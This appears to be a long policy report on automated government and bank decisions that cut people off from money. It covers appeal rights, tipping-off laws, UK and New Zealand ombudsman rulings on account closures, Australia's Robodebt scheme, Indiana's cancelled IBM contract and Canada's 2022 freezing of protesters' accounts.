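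Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must meet requirements including data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. These requirements were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them for benefits and credit systems until 2 December 2027. Even then, they will not apply to every automated cutoff, because the Act does not cover software that only follows rules written by people. A check like HMRC's comparison of travel records would probably not be covered.

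### New rules in the UK and proposals in Australia

The UK kept its own version of Article 22 after leaving the EU, then relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations used to need one of the exceptions to make a serious decision without human involvement. Now they can generally make such decisions as long as they tell the person and let them comment, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, so they matter most for disability benefits. Claimants of other benefits now depend more on their ability to object after the decision.

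Australia has two proposals from 2026. One is the government's framework for automated decisions, which follows the public inquiry into Robodebt. In 2023 the inquiry called for a clear way to have automated decisions reviewed, plain explanations of how they work, and publication of the rules so that independent experts could examine them. The other is a private bill from Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, and is not government policy.

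### What challengers have won

Stewart collected 168 challenges to automated decisions, on subjects from hiring to policing, and recorded whether the challengers had seen evidence of how the system worked. A win meant a judgment, a court order, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

| Access to evidence | Won | Lost | Unfinished | Share of finished cases won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
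| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

The six losses with full access were all lawsuits against online platforms, which US law shields from many claims. Challengers won 21 of the 30 cases in the government benefits group and lost two, and seven were unfinished. They won all 20 finished cases in which they had access to evidence, and one of the three in which they didn't. But the group isn't limited to benefits, and includes challenges to visa processing, school exam grades and the UK Post Office's accounting software.

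Stewart acknowledges that these figures do not show that access causes people to win. Lawyers tend to refuse cases they can't prove, so many weak cases never reach court. Judges may order disclosure more readily when a claim already looks strong. Well-funded challengers, such as government agencies and large campaign groups, had access in all 85 of their finished cases, so their lawyers might explain the wins just as well as the evidence does.

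The way Stewart found and classified the cases adds to the problem. Some cases came from regulators' published enforcement actions, which mostly record the regulators' successes. In borderline cases, Stewart counted challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, so a well-argued case was more likely to count as one with access.

Some of the classifications are also doubtful. The text describes three losing cases as having had access, but the appendix lists them as having none. SyRI appears as a case with full access, although the state never disclosed its risk model. Reclassifying all four would change the success rates to 90% with access and 22% without. The gap would still be wide, but the 22% figure would be based on only nine cases.

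Pi and colleagues studied 43 cases in more depth. They chose varied cases from 87 candidates found in news reports, the AI Incident Database and earlier research, and stopped when new ones added nothing to their categories. This method can show what tactics agencies and companies use, but not how often challengers win. Both collections also over-represent publicised disputes, and both include the Idaho and Arkansas cases, so they are not independent evidence.

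As in those two states, agencies denied or played down the harm, claimed trade secrecy, argued that people had sued too early, or helped individual challengers without changing the system. Disputes ended fastest when the harm was obvious and a replacement was readily available. In 2020, for example, the UK stopped using an algorithm to set students' exam grades and used teachers' assessments instead. Idaho had no such substitute and still lacks one despite a court order. Winning a single case may change even less, as tribunal rulings against Robodebt showed.

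### People who never appeal

When Michigan reviewed the fraud findings that people had not appealed, it reversed most of them. An agency that takes a lack of appeals as a sign that its decisions are right may therefore be mistaken.

Some of these people had never received proper notice. Others may not have thought an appeal was worth the effort. An appeal makes financial sense only if the amount at stake, multiplied by the chance of winning, exceeds the value of the time and money spent on appealing. If 99% of appeals over South Africa's R370 monthly grant fail, as the groups that sued claim, an appeal over one month's grant is worth R3.70 on average, which might not cover a trip to print the documents. An agency could wrongly take small sums from thousands of people without giving any of them a financial reason to appeal.

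Other people cannot appeal without help. A footnote in *Goldberg* says that an appeal takes "a degree of security, awareness, tenacity, and ability which few dependent people have". In March 2015, 859 people in Idaho's programme had neither a legal guardian nor a close relative living with them. If the formula gave 10% to 15% of them too little, as it did for participants overall, between 86 and 129 of them needed a larger budget and might have had nobody to request it on their behalf.

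Penny Klossner, who coordinated care for people in the programme, said none of her clients could manage an appeal without help, and most couldn't read the notice. A hearing alone usually took two to four hours, after many more hours of gathering documents. The state did not pay anyone specifically to help people appeal. When lawyers asked a manager how the state made sure that people who couldn't find a volunteer to help them could appeal, she answered, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

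An agency can protect such people by making the safer outcome automatic. Arkansas later proposed a rule that would continue care during an appeal unless the person opted out, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services. Someone would still have to start the appeal, which is not necessary with a review of every affected case like Michigan's.

A class action can also help people who never complain. Sixteen people represented the roughly 3,600 in Idaho's programme, and the ruling protected everyone in it. But the sixteen needed lawyers who could work for years without knowing whether anyone would pay them. By 2016 the court had ordered the state to pay $400,234 in legal fees, and the case was still unfinished nine years later.

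## Who can contest a frozen or closed bank account?

A bank customer is less able to contest a decision than a benefit claimant. An agency needs a legal ground to end a benefit, and a tribunal can decide whether the claimant was entitled to it. A bank can usually rely on its contract alone, which lets it close an account after giving notice, or immediately if it suspects fraud. The constitutional right to a fair hearing that helped disabled people in Idaho binds the government but generally not private companies such as banks. Laws against "tipping off" a suspect can also stop a bank from explaining its decision.

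### What a bank may not tell its customer

| | What the bank may not reveal | Limits of the ban |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK | That someone has reported a suspicion to the authorities, or that a money-laundering investigation is planned or under way | Applies only if revealing it is likely to prejudice an investigation |
| EU, from July 2027 | That the bank is assessing or has assessed a transaction as suspicious, that it is passing on information, or that an analysis is or may be under way | Applies even if telling the customer would do no harm |
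| US | That a suspicious activity report exists, or anything that would reveal one | Does not cover the facts behind the report |

The UK offence of "tipping off", in the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*, carries up to two years in prison. In 2026 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of William Osmond, a solicitor who told a client that investigators were asking about a £4 million property loan. Prosecutors do not have to prove that a disclosure damaged the investigation or that the person meant it to, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of the case, *Court of Appeal clarifies scope of POCA "tipping off" offence*. The Act protects someone who neither knew nor suspected that the disclosure was likely to harm the investigation, but a bank employee can avoid having to rely on that protection by saying nothing.

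Article 73 of the EU's new money-laundering regulation, *Prohibition of disclosure* (2024), allows a bank to discuss its suspicion with another bank involved in the same transaction, but not with the customer. The article replaces a ban in an older directive.

US banks may tell customers which transactions worried them, including the dates, amounts and people involved. FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit, and four banking regulators confirmed this in the *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026). A US bank could not tell the man who sold his van that it had reported him, but it could tell him that it was closing his account because $9,000 arrived one day and left the next. He could then send the receipt.

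The statement does not require banks to explain anything, and they have a legal reason not to. A federal law quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *Liability shield* protects a bank from lawsuits for reporting a customer or for not telling the customer about the report. A bank that does explain could break the law if it is careless about what it says.

### When a bank may close an account

The UK strengthened its rules on account closures in 2026. Under *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025*, a bank that wants to end an open-ended contract made on or after 28 April 2026 must give at least 90 days' notice. It must also explain its reasons in enough detail for the customer to understand them, and say how to complain. For older contracts, such as one for an account opened in 2015, the minimum is still two months and the bank has no general duty to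 give reasons. The two-month rule came from EU law and still applies in the EU. US federal law sets no general notice period.

Even under a new contract, a UK bank can close an account without notice or an explanation if:

- It cannot complete the checks on the customer that money-laundering law requires.
- Immigration law requires it to close the account.
- It has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has used, is using or will use the account in connection with a serious crime.
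- The financial regulator or a minister requires the closure.
- It reasonably believes that the customer has probably committed an offence while supplying goods or services, and used the account in connection with it.

A bank that closes an account because the customer harassed its staff, or gave false information to open it, must still explain the decision but does not have to wait 90 days.

The Treasury widened the exception for serious crime while drafting the rules. At first, a bank would have needed a reasonable belief that the account was involved in a crime. The government lowered the standard to reasonable suspicion after the financial industry objected that it would be too hard to meet, according to HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment)* (2025). In the House of Lords, one speaker welcomed the longer notice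 period but criticised the "wide-ranging exemptions", according to Westminster Brief's *Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025*.

These exceptions could cover most closures. UK banks closed 453,230 accounts in 2025 and mainly cited financial crime (O'Donnell, 2026, *Debanking skyrockets to record high as nearly 500,000 accounts shut down*), though some of those cases might not meet the legal test. A bank must still give notice and reasons if it closes an account because the customer is unprofitable or might embarrass it. But the regulations cover only closures, so they don't entitle someone whose account is frozen to an explanation.

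### What each remedy can do

| Route | Possible result | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The bank's complaints process | The bank reverses its decision or pays compensation | Up to eight weeks in the UK |
| Ombudsman | Compensation, an apology or a corrected fraud record, but rarely a reopened account | Under three months for about half of UK cases |
| Court | An order to release money, pay damages or correct a record | Over 18 months so far in one US dispute |
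| Data access request | A copy of the customer's data, possibly with parts withheld | One month in the UK and EU, or up to three if the request is complex |
| Challenge to a shared fraud record | Removal or correction | Two years in one UK case |
| Application for a basic account | A new account, but not the old one | Ten working days in the EU |

An ombudsman settles complaints free of charge, without a court. UK customers can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service if the bank rejects their complaint or doesn't answer it within eight weeks, Lipson reports in *Locked out*, an investigation for the consumer group Which?. Suppose a customer complains on the day she gets 90 days' notice that her account will close, the bank takes all eight weeks to answer, and the ombudsman takes three months. She would get a decision about 57 days after the account closes. The new regulations don't require the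 bank to keep the account open while she waits.

Courts have more power, but they are expensive. *Frozen or stolen?* (Place, 2026) reports that Kyle Horn, who owns a precious-metals business in San Diego, is suing Bank of America over about $50,000 that he says has been frozen for 18 months. Tim Thomas, a lawyer interviewed by Lipson, said that UK customers whose complaints to the ombudsman fail can sue only over inaccurate use of their personal data, which is "extremely expensive". Customers can have a stronger case if the police ordered the freeze, because they can then challenge the state as well as the bank. Arjun Peethambaran did this in India and regained the use of his salary.

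A data access request may show the customer what to dispute, such as the wrong label on Atilio Andrade's business, but it cannot unfreeze the account. UK and EU law also let banks withhold information if releasing it would make crime harder to detect.

### Ombudsmen judge the bank's suspicion

At 3.20am on 1 October 2025, software at Kroo, a UK bank, flagged a customer's regular payment to another account in his own name. The bank blocked his whole account until just after 5pm, and he had to make eleven missed payments by hand. It paid him £40 as a gesture of goodwill.

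In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6048841*, the ombudsman rejected a Kroo customer's complaint. He accepted that Kroo's systems had wrongly flagged a payment, but found that the flag gave the bank reasonable grounds to restrict the account. He also wrote that banks decide how much risk to take "as a matter of their commercial judgment".

By that reasoning, a false alert can justify the block that follows it. The customer could have won by showing that the bank handled the alert badly, but not by showing that the payment was legitimate. This is easier to accept for a 14-hour block than for a freeze of several months.

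In New Zealand, a customer called Bianca had opened accounts for later use when a fraudulent payment of NZ$1,756 arrived in one of them. She helped return the money, but the bank closed her accounts. *Bank entitled to close customer's accounts despite her innocence in fraudulent transaction* (Banking Ombudsman Scheme, 2026) reports that the ombudsman accepted she was innocent but found that this did not limit the bank's discretion to close her accounts. The bank had given her notice and considered her reply. It could have given her a warning instead, but did not have to.

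Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank entitled to close account over fraud concerns* (2026) describes another case, in which a bank closed the account of a man called James after a buyer disputed a NZ$50 payment for an identification card. James sent the bank his emails with the buyer and said the closure had disrupted his benefit payments. The ombudsman again found for the bank because it had acted reasonably and explained its decision.

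The ombudsman required stronger evidence when a bank reported its suspicion to others. Howard had let his son use his bank card, and NZ$300 from a scam arrived in the account and was spent. When the bank asked Howard for information, he promised the same day to send his son's messages. The next day the bank told him it was closing his accounts, and it reported him on a shared fraud database as a knowing accomplice. According to the Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank lacked sufficient evidence to report customer as complicit in scam* (2026), the bank had no firm evidence that he knew about the fraud and had not given him a fair chance to reply. The bank corrected the report, apologised and paid him NZ$500. The closure stood because the ombudsman thought a fair process would probably have led to the same result.

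An ombudsman could go further by asking whether a less drastic step would have protected the bank. Indian courts did something similar when they told banks to hold only the disputed sum. Closing Bianca's accounts may have slightly lowered the bank's risk, but the ombudsman didn't require the bank to show that this justified her loss.

### How many people complain

The UK ombudsman's figures on closures are older than its figures on complaints in general:

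| Period | Complaints counted | Number | Share upheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022-23 | Closures of current accounts | At least 1,389 | 25% |
| 2022-23 | Account closures, including businesses | About 2,700 | About 27% |
| 2023-24 | Account closures, including businesses | Almost 3,900 | 36% |
| 2025-26 | Everything about current accounts | 32,900 | 30%, across all products |
| April to June 2026 | All products | 53,600 | 26% |

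The first row comes from Lipson, and the next two come from Today in the Markets' *'Debanking' complaints to UK financial ombudsman surge* and Grampian Online. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year* gives the 2025-26 figures. In the most recent quarter, the Financial Ombudsman Service upheld 30% of complaints, excluding a large group about car finance.

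Banks closed about 408,000 accounts in 2023-24, by O'Donnell's count, and the ombudsman received roughly one complaint for every hundred closures. Many of the customers who did not complain were presumably criminals or had little use for the account, but some may not have known that they could complain.

The share of complaints upheld does not measure how many complainants were innocent. The Kroo customer and Bianca both lost, although the ombudsmen accepted they had done nothing wrong. Disputed closures may also rest on weaker or stronger evidence than the many closures nobody disputes.

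### How one bank's suspicion reaches the others

In the UK, a bank that thinks a customer has misused an account can record a marker in the National Fraud Database, run by Cifas, a membership body for the financial industry. The marker lasts six years, and hundreds of banks, lenders, insurers and phone companies can see it.

Members decide for themselves whom to accept, but many are likely to reject someone with a marker. If five banks turn the same person down, they may appear to have made five separate judgements, although only the first examined what happened. The rejected applications can also damage the person's credit score, which gives lenders another reason to refuse.

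The first bank does not have to tell the customer about the marker, and the marker does not appear on a credit report. To find it, the customer has to send Cifas a data access request with two forms of identification. She can then complain to the bank that recorded it, then to Cifas, and finally to the ombudsman.

As in Howard's case, a bank needs more than a reasonable suspicion to place a marker. Lipson quotes a decision in which the UK ombudsman said a bank was justified in closing a woman's account but had to remove her marker, because it had not shown that she took part in the fraud. A customer can therefore get a marker removed, so that other banks no longer see it, and still lose her account.

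Lipson reported at least 1,155 complaints about Cifas in a year, with 31% upheld. Cifas replied that the ombudsman had overturned very few cases compared with the 409,000 its members recorded in 2022, and that its database had helped prevent £1.6 billion of fraud that year. But people cannot challenge a marker they don't know about, which was also a problem with Michigan's fraud findings.

Banks may soon share more of their suspicions about customers. In July 2026, two US regulators encouraged banks to use wider legal protections for exchanging information about fraud (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC, FDIC encourage banks to share data on fraud*). The EU's new regulation allows banks to form partnerships for the same purpose (European Union, 2024, *Exchange of information in the framework of partnerships for information sharing*). Sharing makes it harder for a real money mule to move to another bank.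 It also makes a mistake more harmful, so the bank that first shares a suspicion needs better evidence than it would need to monitor the account itself.

### The right to a basic account

A 2014 directive gives people legally resident in the EU the right to a basic payment account, which lets them receive money, make payments and withdraw cash. The right covers asylum seekers and people with no fixed address. A bank must open the account or refuse within ten working days of receiving a complete application. It must refuse if opening the account would break anti-money-laundering rules, and it can generally refuse someone who already has a similar account in the same country.

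The directive also limits when a bank can close a basic account. Its list of grounds includes "deliberately" using the account for illegal purposes, but not suspected misuse. Bianca's innocence would therefore have mattered if she had held such an account in the EU. Countries can add limited grounds to prevent abuse, and money-laundering law can still stop a bank from serving someone whose identity it cannot check.

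The UK kept a version of the EU right to a basic bank account after leaving the EU. O'Donnell reports that Britons have no legal right to a bank account, but HM Treasury's memorandum describes a duty on designated banks to offer basic accounts to eligible consumers. A bank can still refuse or close a basic account on grounds set out in law.

A basic account would let someone receive a salary or benefit while they dispute a closure, but it does not release money in a frozen account. Basic accounts are also meant for consumers, so the owner of a takeaway restaurant could lose the business's account and have no right to another.

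### Keeping investigations secret without leaving customers in the dark

FinCEN justifies secrecy on the grounds that a warning could alert a suspect, discourage banks from reporting, or endanger the employee who made the report. In the Osmond case, the Court of Appeal added that a warned suspect might destroy evidence or agree on a story with others.

The reasons for secrecy are strongest while the account is still open and the suspect knows nothing. Once a bank has frozen an account, even a careless criminal will realise that something is wrong. Naming the suspicious payment could still help a launderer learn which patterns the software detects. But an innocent customer often needs to know only which payment raised suspicion in order to send the right document.

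Pratt (2026), in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure*, proposes requiring banks to give the explanations that US regulators now allow, while keeping the reports themselves secret. This need not be expensive. HM Treasury estimates that the UK's longer notice period and duty to explain will cost firms £76.1 million over ten years, or about £17 per closure at the 2025 rate. The cost per explanation will be higher because many closures are exempt.

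Some investigations would still be too sensitive for even a limited explanation. In those cases, an independent reviewer could read the whole file, including any report, and tell the customer only whether the restriction should continue. The reviewer could also ask the customer a neutral question, such as "Where did this money come from?", and check the answer against the file.

The UK ombudsman can already accept evidence in confidence, so it could do part of this work. EU and US law would probably need to change. In the EU, Article 73 allows disclosure to supervisors and investigators, among others, but does not mention ombudsmen, and in the US, the law tightly restricts who may see a suspicious activity report. The reviewer would also need a different test from the one in Bianca's case. If a bank can close an innocent person's account after a fair process, a reviewer who reads the secret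 file and finds her innocent still has no reason to reopen the account.

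## Why do failing systems keep running?

Australia's Robodebt scheme billed hundreds of thousands of people for debts that had no legal basis. It ran for more than four years, although government lawyers had questioned its method before it began. Ministers could have stopped it at any time, and one eventually did with a single announcement. Its duration is therefore evidence of ordinary dependence, in which the people in charge can reverse a system but have reasons not to.

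### How averaging produced false debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. From 2015 the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, compared the earnings people had reported with the totals their employers had given the tax office. If the figures differed and the person didn't explain why, the department, much as Michigan did, averaged the employer's total over the period the employer had named, often the whole year.

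Suppose a woman earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and truthfully reports no income while she claims benefits for the other 13. Averaging spreads her $26,000 evenly over the year, at $1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden $13,000 while on benefits. If $1,000 of income would have cut her benefit by $400 a fortnight, she gets a bill for $5,200, and a 10% penalty brings it to $5,720. Averaging also understates her income in the fortnights when she worked, but she claimed nothing then, so that error doesn't reduce her bill.

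She could receive this bill by answering honestly. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can demand documents, examined the scheme in 2022 and 2023, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces its overview. The department's letters asked people to confirm their annual earnings online but didn't warn them that the department would then average the figures. Staff left their division's phone number out of the letters to save money. The department also asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, though its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months.

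Before Robodebt, staff used the same tax data to pick about 20,000 cases a year with the strongest signs of overpayment. They contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Under Robodebt, the person had to disprove the debt. The department could deduct it from current benefits, take a tax refund or send debt collectors.

The department had evidence that averaging was inaccurate. In 2014 it found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff had calculated by hand, according to a summary of the inquiry's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. That percentage doesn't show how large the errors were, but it should have prompted the department to investigate further.

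### Booked savings and buried advice

The government elected in 2013 had made cutting debt a priority. In February 2015 officials told Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, that the plan would need a change in the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few weeks later didn't mention averaging and said no change in the law was needed. The Royal Commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled by not asking why the warning had disappeared.

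In its May 2015 budget, the government counted on $1.7 billion in savings over five years from a package of welfare measures, mostly from Robodebt. It promised this money before the department had tested whether the debts were real. Later budgets extended the scheme to more years of past earnings.

In September 2016 the department went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. By January 2017 the media had published many reports of wrong debts, and one report described a young man's suicide. The department suspended averaging for some cases from February to August and added a manual step before it calculated an averaged debt. But ministers defended the scheme, and averaging continued.

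By then the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, had two contradictory legal opinions. In 2014 its lawyers had warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In January 2017 one of them wrote that the government could use averaging "as a last resort", but cited no law or court case that allowed it. Officials first gave only the second opinion to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme. When he pressed for the 2014 opinion, they falsely told him that the scheme had changed since then. In April 2017 he reported that the system's rules reflected the law, and ministers cited his report against their critics for the next two years.

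Another warning came in August 2018, when the law firm Clayton Utz wrote in a draft opinion that the method was not permissible. Social Services paid the firm's invoice but left the opinion in draft and did nothing about it.

Some of this was deliberate deception, not just reluctance to change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six people the inquiry had referred to it. One had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they prepared the Cabinet proposal, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Morrison.

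### Losing quietly at the tribunal

People could challenge their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and many won. In numerous cases the tribunal ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. It didn't publish its first-tier decisions, so other people with the same problem had no easy way to learn of them. Human Services could have appealed its losses to the second tier, where the decisions would have become public, according to The Canberra Times. Instead it recalculated the individual debts as the tribunal had ordered and kept averaging everyone else's earnings.

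The manager in charge of appeals told the inquiry that her branch could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year (The New Daily, 2023). This is a weak defence, because in April 2017 she had sent the department's chief lawyer a summary of the Robodebt cases. An update in May included a March ruling that averaging was unlawful, and noted that there were no grounds for appeal.

### What ended Robodebt

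In February 2019 a woman named Masterton asked the Federal Court to review her debt. Government lawyers advised that averaging could not prove she owed anything. Human Services recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge ruled on averaging. But the lawyers had also suggested getting an opinion from the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers.

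The department took five months to send the request. The answer, which arrived on 24 September 2019, was that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without evidence that the person had earned a steady income. The minister didn't learn of this until 29 October. On 19 November he announced that the government would stop raising debts from averaged data alone. Soon afterwards the government settled a second case, brought by Deanna Amato, and accepted a court declaration that such data could not prove a debt.

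The scheme closed completely in June 2020. Up to 2021-22, it saved an estimated $406 million, compared with the $4.77 billion in savings budgeted, and cost $971 million to set up, run and unwind. The government had kept the scheme for the savings, but lost about $565 million on it.

### The settlements

Victims began a class action on the day of the minister's announcement. In 2020 the government agreed to refund $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel $1.75 billion in debts. A court approved a further settlement of about $112 million in 2021.

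The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had never seen. In September 2024 two class action members, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, used them to seek an appeal against the 2021 settlement, arguing that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had recklessly ignored the possibility. The government agreed to a new settlement, which Beach approved in June 2026 (*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, 2026).

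The government will pay up to $548.5 million on top of the 2021 amount, including up to $475 million for victims. People who paid money they did not owe can take a fixed $1,750. Others who received an unlawful debt can get $1,000 if they show that it caused them a loss. People in either group can instead ask for an individual assessment, which may bring more but could take until July 2028. The government also announced legislation to exempt the payments from tax and benefit income tests, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*.

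About 125,000 people registered for the new settlement, according to SBS. That is less than a third of the 433,000 who had received unlawful debts. One class member objected that vulnerable people might not realise they had to register, because the first settlement had not required it. The New Daily (2026) puts the government's total cost at more than $2.4 billion.

### Indiana pays to get out

Indiana did cancel a failing system. In 2006 the US state hired IBM on a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to lead a group of companies in automating much of the processing of applications for food stamps, Medicaid and other benefits. After three years and dozens of complaints, Governor Mitch Daniels cancelled the contract. IBM blamed its performance partly on the recession and on floods in 2008, according to Inside INdiana Business' *Supreme Court Rules For State Over IBM*.

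The two sides then spent about ten years in court. In 2012 a judge rejected the state's entire $400 million claim, IBM said in a statement quoted by Law360 (2012). Four years later the Indiana Supreme Court ruled that IBM had broken the contract but that the state still owed the company nearly $50 million, the Associated Press reported in *IBM breached contract, but Indiana owes it $50 million* (2016). The debt was for unpaid fees and equipment, according to the state's law firm, Barnes & Thornburg (2017).

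A trial judge then set the state's damages at $128 million. Once the state's debt to IBM was subtracted, the company had to pay about $78 million, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 2019, according to Case Clips' *IBM v. State* (2019). The damages were meant to cover Indiana's losses from the broken contract, including extra spending on a replacement system, so the state did not make a profit.

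Indiana could have done worse. One Supreme Court judge argued that the replacement cost more than anything IBM had promised to build, and that the contract capped damages for those extra costs at $3 million. If his view had prevailed and all $125 million of the state's direct damages had fallen under that cap, Indiana would have owed IBM about $46.5 million. Daniels could not have known the outcome in 2009, and a more cautious governor might have kept the system for the remaining seven years.

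### Which explanations fit?

Savings targets explain much of why Robodebt kept running. A government that cancels a measure after budgeting for its savings has to find the money elsewhere or admit to a larger deficit. Alan Tudge, the human services minister in 2017, also believed that Cabinet's decision required him to carry out the scheme. But HMRC also had a savings target, £350 million over five years, and still stopped new Child Benefit enquiries within weeks.

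The difference may be that HMRC could keep most of its method. It only had to check payroll records earlier and ask people before stopping their money. Robodebt's savings came from averaging, the faulty step. In its 2015 pilot, about 60% of people never replied, and without averaging the department would have had to investigate their earnings itself. A savings target is probably most likely to keep a mistake in place when the savings depend on that mistake.

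A shortage of staff and skills is a weaker explanation for why Robodebt kept running, because the department could have switched it off without interrupting anyone's benefits. The department had to hire extra workers to keep the scheme going, because the online system had failed. The government had promised to check 866,857 possible overpayments from just three years, which would have taken 43 years of manual checks at the old rate of 20,000 a year. But the department could have dropped that promise, and the Royal Commission thought the old checks had probably already found most of the money.

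Dependence on a contractor matters more when the software processes the benefits themselves, as it did in Indiana. That dependence could also make it expensive for Michigan to replace Deloitte, which runs the state's Medicaid software. But it doesn't explain why Robodebt kept running, since the department's own staff devised that scheme. PricewaterhouseCoopers prepared a report on the scheme's faults in 2017, but the department never took delivery of it.

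Some systems last because only the people they harm can see the errors. Robodebt's notices didn't explain how the department had calculated a debt, so each person saw one baffling bill rather than a pattern. In Australia's unlawful benefit cancellations, even the victims had little chance of spotting the error, because they knew they had missed a task but probably didn't know that an officer was supposed to consider excusing them. But hidden errors can't explain why Robodebt continued for almost three years after newspapers had exposed it.

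Settling claims one by one helps explain why Robodebt kept running. An agency gains by dropping a single debt when *d* < *qT*, where *d* is the size of the debt, *q* is the chance that a court would rule against the whole scheme, and *T* is the total at stake. Robodebt's unlawful debts came to at least $1.763 billion, or about $4,070 per person. Even if the government had put its chance of losing at 1 in 1,000, letting a case go to a ruling would have had an expected cost of $1.76 million. So it made financial sense to drop one person's $4,070 debt, whether or not officials believed that income averaging was lawful.

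Dropping the debts of people who complain costs the government little as long as few do. If it had dropped 400 debts of average size, it would have lost about $1.6 million, or roughly 0.1% of the total. A class action makes this tactic harder, because paying off one person doesn't end the case for the others, and in Australia a judge must approve any settlement. But Robodebt's class action began only on the day the government halted the scheme. Masterton's individual case had already ended the scheme indirectly, by prompting the request to the Solicitor-General.

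The longer the government waited, the more it would have to pay back. By late January 2017 it had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people through the online system. By the end, the total, including earlier manual cases, was more than four times that number.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended changes aimed at several of these causes. It recommended that budget proposals state whether they need a change in the law and include any legal advice on that question. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-tier rulings on benefits. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has since carried out the recommendations on the budget process and on dealing with the Ombudsman.

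### How long did it take to stop?

| System | Start | First credible warning | Halt | Restart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robodebt | July 2015 | Late 2014, from government lawyers | November 2019 | None |
| MiDAS fraud findings, Michigan | October 2013 | Date unclear | August 2015, for decisions by computer alone | Reviews continued with staff |
| Unlawful cancellations under the Targeted Compliance Framework, Australia | April 2022 | September 2023, from outside lawyers | July 2024 | Planned for early 2027 |
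| Child Benefit travel checks, UK | 2025, after a pilot | Mid-October 2025, from a rise in calls | End of October 2025 | March 2026 |

The gap between warning and halt was about two weeks for Child Benefit, ten months for the Australian cancellations and almost five years for Robodebt. These figures depend heavily on what counts as a credible warning. The Robodebt gap was just under three years if counted from the public outcry of January 2017. The gap for the Australian cancellations was more than three years if counted from April 2021, when Services Australia first asked what the amendment would mean. In the Child Benefit case, the Home Office had warned HMRC before the pilot that travel data could not establish where someone lived.

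The agencies also faced different consequences for stopping. HMRC could pause its checks without admitting that they were unlawful, and it later resumed them. The Australian government had to refund hundreds of millions of dollars once it accepted that averaging could not prove a debt.

All four systems are in the table because someone exposed them. Adding systems whose faults nobody has found would make failing systems look more persistent, while adding those that an agency corrected before the public noticed would make them look less so. The four cases therefore can't show how long a failing system typically runs before someone stops it.

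In Australia, a fault in how the benefits agency divided people's earnings between payment periods stayed hidden for years. The agency used this method, called income apportionment and separate from Robodebt's averaging, until a change in the law ended the practice in December 2020. The agency and Social Services told the Ombudsman of a problem with the method only in February 2023, according to Open Legal Blog Archive (2023).

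The Royal Commission also proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. If that body audited some systems at random, instead of waiting for complaints, it could estimate how many faulty ones are still running.

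## When has access to money been cut off to control people?

Some Robodebt officials lied to protect the scheme, but the government ran it to save money, not to change how people behaved. In other cases, governments have cut people off to make protesters go home, keep angry bank customers away, push immigrants out or punish judges for a ruling. Some customers also accuse banks of closing accounts over politics or religion, which is much harder to prove.

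### Canada freezes protesters' accounts

In late January 2022, hundreds of trucks and other vehicles blocked the centre of Ottawa in a protest against COVID-19 rules. Other protesters blocked border crossings. On 14 February the Canadian government declared an emergency under the Emergencies Act, which no government had used before. The next day it ordered banks, insurers and crowdfunding sites to freeze the assets of anyone who took part, even indirectly, in the banned protests, and they did not need a court order to do so.

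The police chose most of the targets. The RCMP, Canada's national police force, gave banks the names of influential protesters and of people who refused to move their vehicles, but never a list of donors, according to its *Statement on the freezing of financial accounts* (2022). Police passed on details of about 57 people and organisations, and financial institutions froze about 257 accounts, according to the Federal Court of Appeal's *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026). The finance department counted about 280 "financial products", including credit cards, worth about C$8 million, according to evidence published by the Parliament of Canada.

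The order also required banks to keep looking for protesters among their own customers, but gave no method for finding them. The police suggested that banks "leverage the news" and social media. According to openparliament.ca, a lawyer for the banks' trade association told a parliamentary committee that banks had found only a small number of names this way. If they had searched harder, they could easily have frozen the account of someone who had the same name as a protester.

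The order made no exception for joint accounts, so a protester's spouse could lose access to money too. The government argued that an exception would have let protesters get around the freeze. The order also gave people no way to challenge it. According to openparliament.ca, a police superintendent told Parliament that officers had phoned some people before giving their names to banks. But he wrote in an affidavit that nobody had contacted the suspects identified by the Ottawa and Ontario police. Both statements can be true if the calls went to other people, such as vehicle owners.

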